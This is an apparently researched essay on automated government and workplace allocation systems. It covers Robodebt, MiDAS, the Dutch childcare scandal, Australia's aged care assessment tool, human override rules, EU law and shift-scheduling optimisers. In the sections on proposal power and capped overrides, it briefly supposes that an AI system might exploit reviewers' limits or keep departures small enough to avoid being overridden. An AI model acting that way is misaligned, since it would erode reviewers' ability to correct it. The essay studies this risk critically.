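Appeals had little more effect. Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, set aside debts because averaging alone couldn't prove them. Human Services corrected those cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal to settle the point, but did not. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so people who appealed later rarely learned which arguments had succeeded. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible,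 and the department left it as a draft.

Two Federal Court cases ended the practice. In the first, brought by Madeleine Masterton, the department recalculated her debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The government also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government then settled the second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and agreed to court orders declaring that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data.

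### Refunds, inquiries and compensation

In 2020 the government agreed to refund money it had collected through averaging and to cancel what remained unpaid. According to the commission's overview, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. It settled a class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start. The court approved the settlement in June 2021, and group members received about A$112 million in 2022.

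A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022. The commission's report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and criticised the officials who concealed the legal problem and the oversight bodies that failed to stop the scheme. The scheme was intended to save the government more than A$1 billion, but Murray and colleagues cite a net cost of about A$565 million.

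The inquiry also reopened the question of compensation. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) explains that people had accepted the earlier deal without seeing evidence that later came out at the Royal Commission. Two of them, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, sought to appeal on everyone's behalf. The government agreed to pay a further A$548.5 million, and the court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. It includes A$475 million in compensation, the largest class action settlement in Australian history. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028.

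SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure is higher than the A$565 million because it comes after the new settlement and appears to count cancelled debts, many of which the government was never entitled to collect.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared four other people, including Morrison. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions made during the investigation were not admissible in criminal proceedings.

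Published counts of the people affected range from about 400,000 to 526,000, partly because they measure different things. The 381,000 people who received refunds don't include anyone who never paid. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the government raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. *Robodebt*, by the Australian Greens, a political party, counts 453,000 people against whom the government asserted any kind of debt under the scheme. The Nightly's *Robodebt scandal* reports that the class action had about 450,000 members. ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* gives the highest figure, 526,000 people who received debt notices. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers more loosely to over 500,000 "victims".

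Some of the gap probably comes from people who received a letter, sent in their payslips and then got a debt calculated from those payslips. The Federal Court's notice puts them in a separate category, and they can't claim from the new settlement unless they also had an averaged debt.

About 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, little more than a quarter of the class action's reported membership. Some of the others weren't eligible, but people once again had to answer a government notice by a deadline, and anyone who didn't would get nothing.

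### Michigan, the Netherlands and South Africa

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, with harsher penalties. Its rule-based system, MiDAS, began operating in October 2013 and produced fraud accusations against about 40,000 people over roughly two years. In some cases it spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months and counted a week with no declared earnings as a false claim. The agency sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped checking, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. It could demand a penalty of four times the disputed benefit.

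The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that MiDAS had decided on its own and found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in about 31,000 other cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. Involving staff therefore didn't guarantee a sound decision, but the comparison doesn't show how many errors they prevented, because the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. Michigan agreed in 2022 to pay US$20 million to settle a class action.

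The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did involve a predictive model, which the tax authority used from 2013 to score benefit applications for risk. Officials examined those with high scores. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. In 2021 the country's data protection regulator fined the authority €2.75 million for using nationality data in discriminatory and unlawful ways, including in this model.

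An early official estimate put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised more. The model helped determine who came under suspicion, but most of the severity of the harm came from how officials and the law treated those parents afterwards. Officials demanded a whole year's benefit back over small errors, such as a missing signature or an unpaid share of the childcare bill, and the highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

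South Africa's case concerns refused grants rather than debts. Its Social Relief of Distress grant, created during the pandemic, paid 370 rand a month in 2025 to adults with almost no income. The social security agency checks applicants every month against government databases and bank records, and refuses those who appear to have received more than 624 rand. Bank deposits are a poor proxy for income, since a 700 rand loan from a cousin for a funeral can make an applicant look too well off for the grant.

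On 23 January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that much of this process was unlawful and unconstitutional. It objected to treating any money received as income, accepting applications only online, and preventing applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal. The government sought leave to appeal. Under South African law this ordinarily suspends a court's orders until the appeal is over, so the ruling alone did not oblige the agency to change how it screened people.

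The errors in the four countries came from different kinds of software, and in the Dutch case largely from the law. In all four, people with sparse or misleading records had to prove the records wrong, usually without knowing how officials had used them.

### Whether the software gained any influence

One can fairly object that Robodebt has little to do with systems gaining power, because officials chose a simple formula, knew about the legal problem and defended the scheme for years. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that "it is not the machine that failed" but human judgement about what the machine could do. Murray and colleagues point out that the harms were entirely predictable because the algorithm was so simple.

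Robodebt is poor evidence that automated systems escape human control. In 2015, before the online system existed, department staff ran a manual version that also raised debts by averaging the yearly tax figure when people didn't respond, so the rule could do harm even when people applied it. Officials concealed the scheme's problems, and the government was able to abandon averaging with a ministerial announcement.

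Allocation-based influence doesn't require software with goals, so the objection doesn't rule it out. The same officials, equally keen on savings, had previously managed about 20,000 reviews a year, many of which would have ended with a phone call. The online system sent 20,000 notices a week. The government may have wanted Robodebt because of hostility to welfare recipients, but that can't explain how the department reached so many of them.

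Automation also reduced the number of people who had to go along with the policy. Under the old process, raising hundreds of thousands of wrong debts would have required many compliance officers to ignore what employers told them. Some would probably have refused, or at least asked questions. Once the rule was in the software, one officer's doubts no longer delayed the next debt. Colleen Taylor, a department employee, tried to raise concerns internally in 2017, but the averaging continued.

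Influence passed from junior staff to a few officials and designers, not only to ministers. These officials and designers determined how the calculation would work, and their choice then applied to hundreds of thousands of people. The Cabinet committee that approved the measure had formal authority over the scheme, but the proposal it received left out income averaging. A more capable AI system could make this kind of transfer larger.

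The senior officials who left legal advice in draft and misled the Ombudsman had savings to deliver and a minister to satisfy. They weren't placing too much trust in a computer, which makes a common psychological explanation less convincing. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* observes that many people recognised the flaws without challenging the system's output, and suggests that a dislike of uncertainty was one reason. That may be true of some staff.

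Transparency could also have achieved only a limited amount, because outsiders had worked out what was wrong with averaging within about three months of the full launch, yet the scheme continued for almost three more years. The simplicity of the rule helped them, and finding the error in a learned model like the Dutch one would be much harder. Publishing the rules for independent experts to examine, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended, would help people find such errors sooner, but a government that profits from an error may still decline to fix it. Carney similarly argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms made or planned since protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper reasons such schemes arise. He is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped to prompt the Clayton Utz advice.

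## How a recommendation becomes the decision when a human must approve it

Robodebt could raise a debt without an official looking at the case. Many other allocation systems only make recommendations, which take effect once an official approves them. Governments often rely on that approval as the main safeguard, but it is a weak one if the official knows little about the case or has no better basis for a decision. In Australia's aged care system, officials have to approve funding levels that they aren't allowed to change.

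### Formal authority without information

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) shows how a superior can keep the right to decide and still lose control of most decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look alike at first, some of which would be disastrous. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e.

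A superior who learns the projects' payoffs picks the project that is best for the superior. If only the subordinate learns them, the subordinate proposes a favourite and the superior accepts it, because choosing blindly could be disastrous and the two want roughly similar things. If neither learns them, they do nothing. The subordinate's choice therefore becomes the decision with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the superior learns the payoffs and e is the probability that the subordinate does.

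Suppose e is 0.9 and E is 0.5, so the superior finds out half the time. The subordinate's proposal prevails with probability (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.45. If the superior then takes on so much other work that E falls to 0.05, that probability rises to (1 − 0.05) × 0.9 = 0.855. The superior's own choice prevails 5% of the time instead of 50%, although the superior's formal authority hasn't changed.

The superior may have good reason to let this happen. Let B be the value to the superior of the best project, and α the chance that the subordinate's favourite is also the superior's. If any other favourite is harmless but worth nothing to the superior, the superior can expect

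E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B,

minus the cost of the effort spent finding out. Each extra unit of E is then worth (1 − αe) × B. With α at 0.9, that comes to 0.55B when e is 0.5, but only 0.19B when e is 0.9. The better informed the subordinate, the less the superior gains by checking.

Likewise, if the program that ranks pipes becomes more accurate, the water company's manager has less reason to study the list and more reason to spend the morning on something else. The program gains real authority because it is accurate, and the manager may be better off for it.

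Software fits other parts of the model badly. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate gathers more information when the superior is busy, because the subordinate's proposal is then more likely to prevail. A ranking program runs the same computation however closely anyone reviews its output. It also has no favourite project, so the objective it was given has to stand in for the subordinate's preferences.

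More seriously, the superior in the model knows α, and so knows how far to trust a proposal. The manager who signs the pipe list may not know how closely the program's objective matches the company's needs, and the match could worsen for years unnoticed. The model's superior also learns about the projects independently, while the manager may know little about the pipes beyond what the program displays, so even an hour spent on the list might not raise E much. Reviewers can also lose the skill to judge cases if they rarely decide any themselves.

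### When refusing is worse than accepting

A reviewer may have to accept a bad proposal even when they know everything about it. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, 1978) analyses officials who propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level that may suit hardly anybody.

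Suppose the water company's manager thinks that 50 of this year's 200 replacements should be in the city centre. If the manager rejects the program's list, the crews will repeat last year's plan, which had 20 there. That plan is 30 short of what the manager wants, so the manager will accept any list that is off by 30 or less, which means anything from 20 to 80. A proposer who wants as many city-centre replacements as possible can propose 80 and get them.

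If last year's plan had 45 jobs in the centre, the manager would accept no more than 55. The proposer's advantage therefore comes from the bad fallback. Improving the fallback or letting the manager change individual jobs would reduce that advantage, but training the manager or explaining the list wouldn't.

Romer and Rosenthal's result requires a proposer who knows both the fallback and what the reviewer wants, a single offer that the reviewer can't amend, and a reviewer who dislikes 20 too many as much as 20 too few. Most allocation software doesn't meet these conditions. An ordinary ranking program has no information about the manager's limits and isn't designed to target them, and managers can usually swap a few jobs. But a supplier might configure the program to target those limits, and a language-model agent that records which proposals people turned down might target them too.

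Even without a strategic proposer, the model gives a reason to interpret approvals cautiously. If the manager signs a list with 78 jobs in the centre, we learn only that 78 seemed better to the manager than last year's plan. A log of a thousand approvals could look like strong agreement with the software but mostly reflect how bad the alternative was.

### Australia's aged care assessments

Older Australians who want government-funded help at home first need an assessment. An assessor questions the person and enters the answers in software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level. For Support at Home, the main home care programme, a second algorithm sets the person's priority. An official called an assessment delegate then approves the result.

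The software is fairly simple. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes it as a "rules-based algorithm". According to emails and other papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, the funding algorithm considers what the person can do, how well their existing help meets their needs, and then "compounding factors" that make a case more complicated than others like it. Published rules cover the first two layers but leave out the regression equations, which are statistical formulas, used in the third.

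The department collected the data for this algorithm in a three-month trial that began in April 2023 and produced 22,002 assessments. It hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data, but not the model it would build from them. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough for a classification system that would run alongside existing funding assessments. The consultancy said it would be prudent to run such a system for a time before using it to determine anyone's funding.

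Taylor Fry also said it was "out of scope" to examine whether the system would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker. The consultants considered it important to their review that a person might still make the final funding decision, and they urged the department to validate the data further.

They also found that fewer than 3% of participants completed the depression scale or either of the incontinence scales, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for taking them. Few people completed the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded assessors how important the tests were. These gaps make it reasonable to check whether the finished algorithm misjudges people with dementia or depression, though they don't prove that it does.

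Officials told a Senate inquiry that the decision to end the human decision-maker's power to override the tool had already been made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. But Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant in the working group that helped to design the tool, called the finished system a betrayal of the group's intentions, HelloCare (2026) reports. It also reports that assessors had expected to be able to apply clinical judgement to the tool's results.

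The change took effect on 1 November 2025, together with a new Aged Care Act. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life support. They could not override it to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. In its talking points, the department told staff that assessors "must" accept the tool's outcome in such cases.

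Assessors could still override a result, but they had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessor's employer as part of managing its contract. It promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first. Even so, assessors who thought a result was wrong now had a reason not to override it.

The Act still gives the decision to the delegate. The department held that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets the criteria for each level, leaves no room for a different answer. Senator Paul Scarr disputed this in *Senate Speech* in March 2026, pointing out that the section does not mention overriding. If the department's reading is right, the delegate has authority in name only.

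This case is more extreme than Aghion and Tirole's. The superior they describe accepts proposals because of knowing too little, whereas an Australian assessor who has just questioned someone at length may know a good deal and still have to accept the result. Assessors keep some influence over what goes into the tool, since they record the answers and choose which of its 11 clinical tests to use. But an assessor who expects the result to be too low has an incentive to exaggerate the person's difficulties, which would distort the data the department uses to refine the algorithm.

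The department argued for the change on the grounds that people with similar needs should receive the same funding, whoever assesses them, and that a single algorithm achieves this. Human assessors do vary, and money for aged care is limited, so each generous assessment can mean a longer wait for somebody else. The argument is sound if the algorithm measures need well, but an algorithm that measures it badly will consistently underfund the same kinds of people.

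### The fight over overrides

Officials told the Senate that people had requested 989 reviews in the five months after the change, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25, according to *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by opposition politician David Batt. That is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate. Some increase was likely with any new programme, and requests for review don't show how many of the results were wrong.

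Aged Care Guide, an information website, reports that the reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed or set aside 59% of the 224 decisions they ruled on. The error rate among people who did not seek a review could be far lower, since those who do presumably have the strongest grounds for complaint. It could still be substantial, because frail people may not appeal at all.

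Critics outside government raised technical doubts. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. Errors can compound, but they can also partly cancel out, depending on the formula. The article's stronger point is that no study had examined how well the integrated assessments predict the services people later need.

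The department and its critics also disagreed about whether the algorithm had been tested. In its talking points, the department stressed that the algorithm was based on data from more than 22,000 assessments. Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing revealed the algorithm was never trialled before its launch. Both statements can be true, because the 2023 trial tested the questions, and officials then built the algorithm from the answers. The trial therefore couldn't have tested how the algorithm would affect people's funding.

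On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore overrides. The Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock put it forward, and the government opposed it. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. It would also require more transparent decision notices and allow backdated reassessments for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025.

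The bill would let assessors correct the tool in only one direction. That is a reasonable way to protect the person being assessed, but it could steadily raise costs, or lengthen the queue if the budget stays fixed. Neither side has published much about who would pay more or wait longer.

On the day of the vote, Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, had promised the government's own form of human oversight for contested decisions. Under the plan, people would step in on "outlier" cases. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, welcomed the government's willingness to change the law and said it had supplied more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, noted that the government had already exempted people with motor neurone disease,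 and argued that it couldn't do this and still maintain that the tool worked.

In August the Senate went further and called on the government to abolish the tool. The motion, which the Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026) prints in full, describes the IAT as untested and as "systematically under-assessing" people's needs. The motion doesn't oblige the government to act. The evidence published so far better supports the claim that the tool is untested than the claim that it under-assesses needs systematically.

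The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in April and reported on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission. One was to give people plain-language explanations and a route to review, and to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body that monitors and audits such decisions.

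The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, a department official had written in an email about one of those recommendations that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official meant that an expert who had the equations could follow them, while the Ombudsman meant that the public information didn't explain how answers became results. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce people's results.

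In its reply, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier law. The Ombudsman criticized how the department ran the system, but did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often people received wrong ones. The findings about secrecy and review would therefore stand even if a later study found the results mostly sound.

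The Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against an older person's interests. The department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

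A parliamentary committee returned to the subject in late November and recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, as Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reported. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) supports overrides but objects that they would leave the faulty scoring in place. Overrides would help people whose assessors noticed a mistake, but a better algorithm would also help those whose assessors missed it.

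### How often people overrule software

Restoring the right to override doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but they questioned fewer than 1 in 100 results, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019). The reasons included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors, and a belief that the computer was objective.

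A low override rate does not by itself prove that the profiles were accurate. The clerks may have agreed with nearly every profile, but the pressures that AlgorithmWatch describes would discourage overrides even when a clerk saw that a profile was wrong. A clerk who disagreed could also have changed the profile by recording an answer differently during the interview, which would not appear in the statistics as an override.

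Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, behaved very differently. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator, using a predictive model that scores each case from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault gave the model some wrong inputs, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) used this fault in their study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

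They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores the screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. The screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told the screeners about the fault, but they had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records themselves, so in Aghion and Tirole's terms their E was high.

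This evidence is encouraging because it comes from real decisions by experienced staff. But the fault was accidental and affected particular inputs that the screeners could check against other information. They would have had much more trouble noticing a fault in the objective, such as using cost to stand in for illness, because every record on the screen would have been correct.

More discretion can also bring back human bias. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined decisions by judges in Kentucky, where the law recommended release without cash bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override that recommendation for Black defendants than for White defendants with similar scores. Overrides are valuable when they draw on relevant information the software lacks, but they can do harm when they only add the reviewer's prejudice.

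For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to override the software, and others require meaningful human input. Green concluded that the evidence suggests people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for.

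Green also argued that such policies can make matters worse, by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty software and a front-line worker to blame when it fails. Green proposed instead that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. The Allegheny study suggests that some agencies could meet these requirements. Australia's department would have had difficulty, because the outside review it commissioned had explicitly not considered whether the human could be removed from the process.

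### A limited number of overrides

Even a perfect reviewer has limited time, and a supervisor may question a reviewer who overrides too many recommendations. A simple way to model both limits is to cap the number of overrides.

Suppose an official approves 1,000 awards a month and can override 20. The software gives 30 people £2,000 too little and the other 970 people £100 too little, a total shortfall of £157,000. The official knows about every error and uses the overrides to correct 20 of the £2,000 errors, which restores £40,000 and leaves £117,000 uncorrected. The monthly report shows an override rate of 2%, which looks like 98% agreement, although the official disagreed with all 1,000 awards.

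In this example, using an override on a £100 error would mean leaving a £2,000 error alone, so the official lets all the small errors through. With 30 overrides, the official could correct every large error, but £97,000 in small ones would remain. Correcting those would take either another 970 overrides or one change to the formula.

The official in the example is unrealistically well informed. A reviewer who checked 20 cases at random would, on average, find fewer than one of the 30 large errors. The software could flag doubtful cases, but it would then also determine which cases the reviewer checks, and it might assign high confidence to the cases it gets most badly wrong.

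If developers train software to avoid being overridden by its reviewers, it may learn to keep each departure from a reviewer's wishes just small enough to be approved. No single departure would look worth arguing about, but together they could add up to a large one.

In Australia, assessors effectively cannot change someone's level of home support. Reviewers outside the assessment process can still change the decision, but only for people who ask for a review.

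### When the law treats a score as the decision

European law gives people some protection against decisions made by software alone, so it has had to settle when a human's involvement counts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

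Because of the word "solely", an organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every case. Guidelines that EU data protection regulators adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 try to prevent this. They require the human's involvement to be meaningful, not just a token gesture, and the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Australia's delegates would probably not meet that standard, at least for levels of home support. Such a system could still be legal in Europe if a law authorised automated decisions and included suitable safeguards.

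The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a harder case, SCHUFA, on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sells this score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. It told her the score and the general method but withheld the details, including the weights, as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since it was the bank that refused the loan.

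The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges reasoned that counting only the bank's step would leave a gap in people's protection, because the bank would not have the information about the score and the agency would not have to provide it.

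The ruling comes close to making real authority a legal test, because it considers what determined the outcome rather than who signed. But it sets no threshold for "draws strongly", so it is unclear whether it covers a score that decides 70% of cases, or one that supplies a shortlist from which an official freely chooses. Article 22 also protects only people, so a company that a procurement system ranks last can't rely on it. Residents of a street whose pipes never reach the top of a repair list would also have trouble relying on it, since the software scores pipes.

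The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anybody complains. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include deciding eligibility for public benefits and allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

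A European version of the Australian restriction would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 if the Act covered the software. It might not, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The IAT's published layers look like such rules, but its regression equations make it harder to classify. Where Article 14 applies, it guarantees that reviewers can override the software, but it doesn't require anyone to show that they catch errors, which was Green's main complaint about oversight rules.

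It also isn't in force for these systems yet. The original date for most high-risk uses, including benefits and employment, was 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

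## How assigning staff and shifts shapes income, skill and standing

Unlike an older Australian who gets too little home care, a shop worker who loses a Saturday shift often has no procedure for requesting a review, and any review would come too late to restore the shift. Employers make decisions about shifts every week, often with software, and these decisions affect much more than the worker's next payslip.

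### From a forecast to a roster

Scheduling software starts by forecasting demand. For a restaurant, it might predict how many customers will come in each hour from past sales, the weather and planned promotions. It then converts the forecast into a staffing target. If 60 customers will arrive between noon and one o'clock and each takes 4 minutes of a worker's time, the restaurant needs 240 minutes of work in that hour, or four workers who are busy the whole hour. If the restaurant wants them busy only 80% of the time, it needs five.

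The software also has a list of constraints, such as legal rest periods, contracted hours, qualifications and each person's availability. Employees' preferences may count as well, but the software can usually override them by accepting a penalty in its calculation. An optimiser then searches for the cheapest roster that meets the target.

Consider a restaurant that needs three workers from 11:00 to 14:00, one from 14:00 to 17:00, and three again from 17:00 to 20:00. It has three workers, pays them £12 an hour, and pays nothing for gaps between shifts. The optimiser minimises

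£12 × paid hours + p × number of split shifts,

where p is the cost it assigns to making somebody come in twice in one day.

| Roster | Paid hours | Split shifts | Cost at p = £0 | Cost at p = £40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three work 11:00 to 20:00 | 27 | 0 | £324 | £324 |
| One worker has a break from 14:00 to 17:00 | 24 | 1 | £288 | £328 |
| Two workers have a break from 14:00 to 17:00 | 21 | 2 | £252 | £332 |

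A formula that counts only wages effectively sets p, the penalty for a split shift, to zero. Two workers then each give up nine hours of their day and get paid for six. Once p exceeds £36, the wage for the three-hour gap, the optimiser schedules everyone to work straight through. Nobody at the restaurant decided that these two people should have split shifts, and a manager checking the roster would find every hour covered and no rule broken.

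Short-notice changes can arise in the same way. On Monday the software publishes a Saturday roster with everyone working until 20:00. On Friday a forecast of rain lowers the evening target from three workers to two. Cutting one person's last three hours saves £36, and the software will do this if its formula has no penalty for changing a published roster, even if that person has already paid for a babysitter. Some American cities, including Seattle, make employers pay extra for late changes, which in effect adds that penalty to the formula.

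### The trial at Gap

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised trial at the clothing chain Gap that tested whether steadier schedules cost retailers money, as they have often assumed. Shortly before the main trial, Gap told all its US stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to stop using on-call shifts, which managers could cancel a few hours beforehand. The trial therefore tested the effect of further changes.

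The researchers randomly assigned 19 of 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago to receive five more practices, and the other nine served as controls. Managers in the 19 stores tried to keep shift times consistent across the week and to give each employee similar shifts from week to week. They offered a core group a soft guarantee of at least 20 hours a week. Employees could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Some stores also got extra staff at set times, outside their normal budget.

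*Doing Well by Doing Good*, the peer-reviewed analysis, found that productivity rose by 5.1% compared with the control stores from November 2015 to August 2016. Sales rose by 3.3% and the amount of labour fell by 1.8%. The 2018 report put the median rise in sales at 7%, but the later estimate of 3.3% is safer to use. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* attributes the labour savings to greater effort and less lateness.

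The stores' previous schedules had therefore been less profitable than they could have been. Williams and colleagues trace most scheduling algorithms to research on scheduling factory machines. Constantly changing hours can make workers arrive late or lose interest in customers. Machines don't react this way, so people designing formulas for them had no reason to include these effects.

But software wasn't the main cause of unstable hours at Gap. Changes in customer numbers explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in stores' payroll hours, so better forecasts would have removed only part of it. Store managers blamed headquarters for inaccurate information about deliveries, last-minute changes to promotions and visits by company leaders.

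The trial has other limits. It tested several practices together, so it can't show which mattered most, and it didn't compare one scheduling program with another. It ran in 28 stores of a single company, which helped to pay for it. The average employee got no more hours, although the core group did. Still, randomised tests of scheduling in real workplaces are rare, and this one shows that a schedule can be better for both the company and its staff.

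### What workers and managers report

For *Consequences of Routine Work-Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Well-Being* (2019), Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett used Facebook advertisements to recruit 27,792 hourly workers at 80 large American retail and food-service companies. Workers with short notice of their shifts, cancelled shifts and on-call duty slept worse, were more distressed and were less happy than those with stable schedules. These problems were more closely associated with unstable schedules than with low wages.

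This kind of survey can't prove that the schedules caused the distress, since people who are already struggling may end up in the least stable jobs. Seattle's law provides better evidence. In *Improving Health and Economic Security by Reducing Work Schedule Uncertainty*, Harknett, Schneider and Véronique Irwin (2021) compared workers there with similar workers in other cities, before and after the law took effect. Schedules in Seattle became more predictable, and workers reported better sleep, greater happiness and less material hardship.

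Neither study separates schedules made by software from those made by a manager with a spreadsheet. Tech Policy Press reports that nearly 40% of American workers surveyed by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez said algorithms assigned their tasks or schedules. Workers under more intensive management technology were less satisfied with their jobs. The survey report (Equitable Growth, 2024) found that people at all income levels experienced automated management and surveillance, but non-White workers reported more of it.

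Employers give higher figures. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, published by the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries), summarises a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey covered 15 kinds of software that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, including software that allocates work schedules. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

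These numbers include tools that only collect data about workers, and many of the tools involve no AI. The rate for "instruction" tools, 69% in the four European countries, combines shift scheduling with assigning clients and giving task instructions, so it doesn't show how many firms let software write the roster.

About 60% of the managers said the tools improved their decisions, partly by giving them more autonomy. But 28% of those using the tools said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% said they couldn't follow the software's logic. A manager may well feel freer because the roster takes less time to prepare, while understanding less about why shifts are assigned as they are.

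### Pay, practice and colleagues

A schedule can determine who gets the premium for working nights and who works enough hours to qualify for benefits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* describes how employers connect scheduling and timekeeping programs to payroll. A rule in one program can change someone's pay in another, for example through an automatic meal-break deduction or a flag that removes a bonus. Payroll records often show the resulting amount but not the rule that produced it, so a labour inspector who has only those records may not be able to tell what went wrong.

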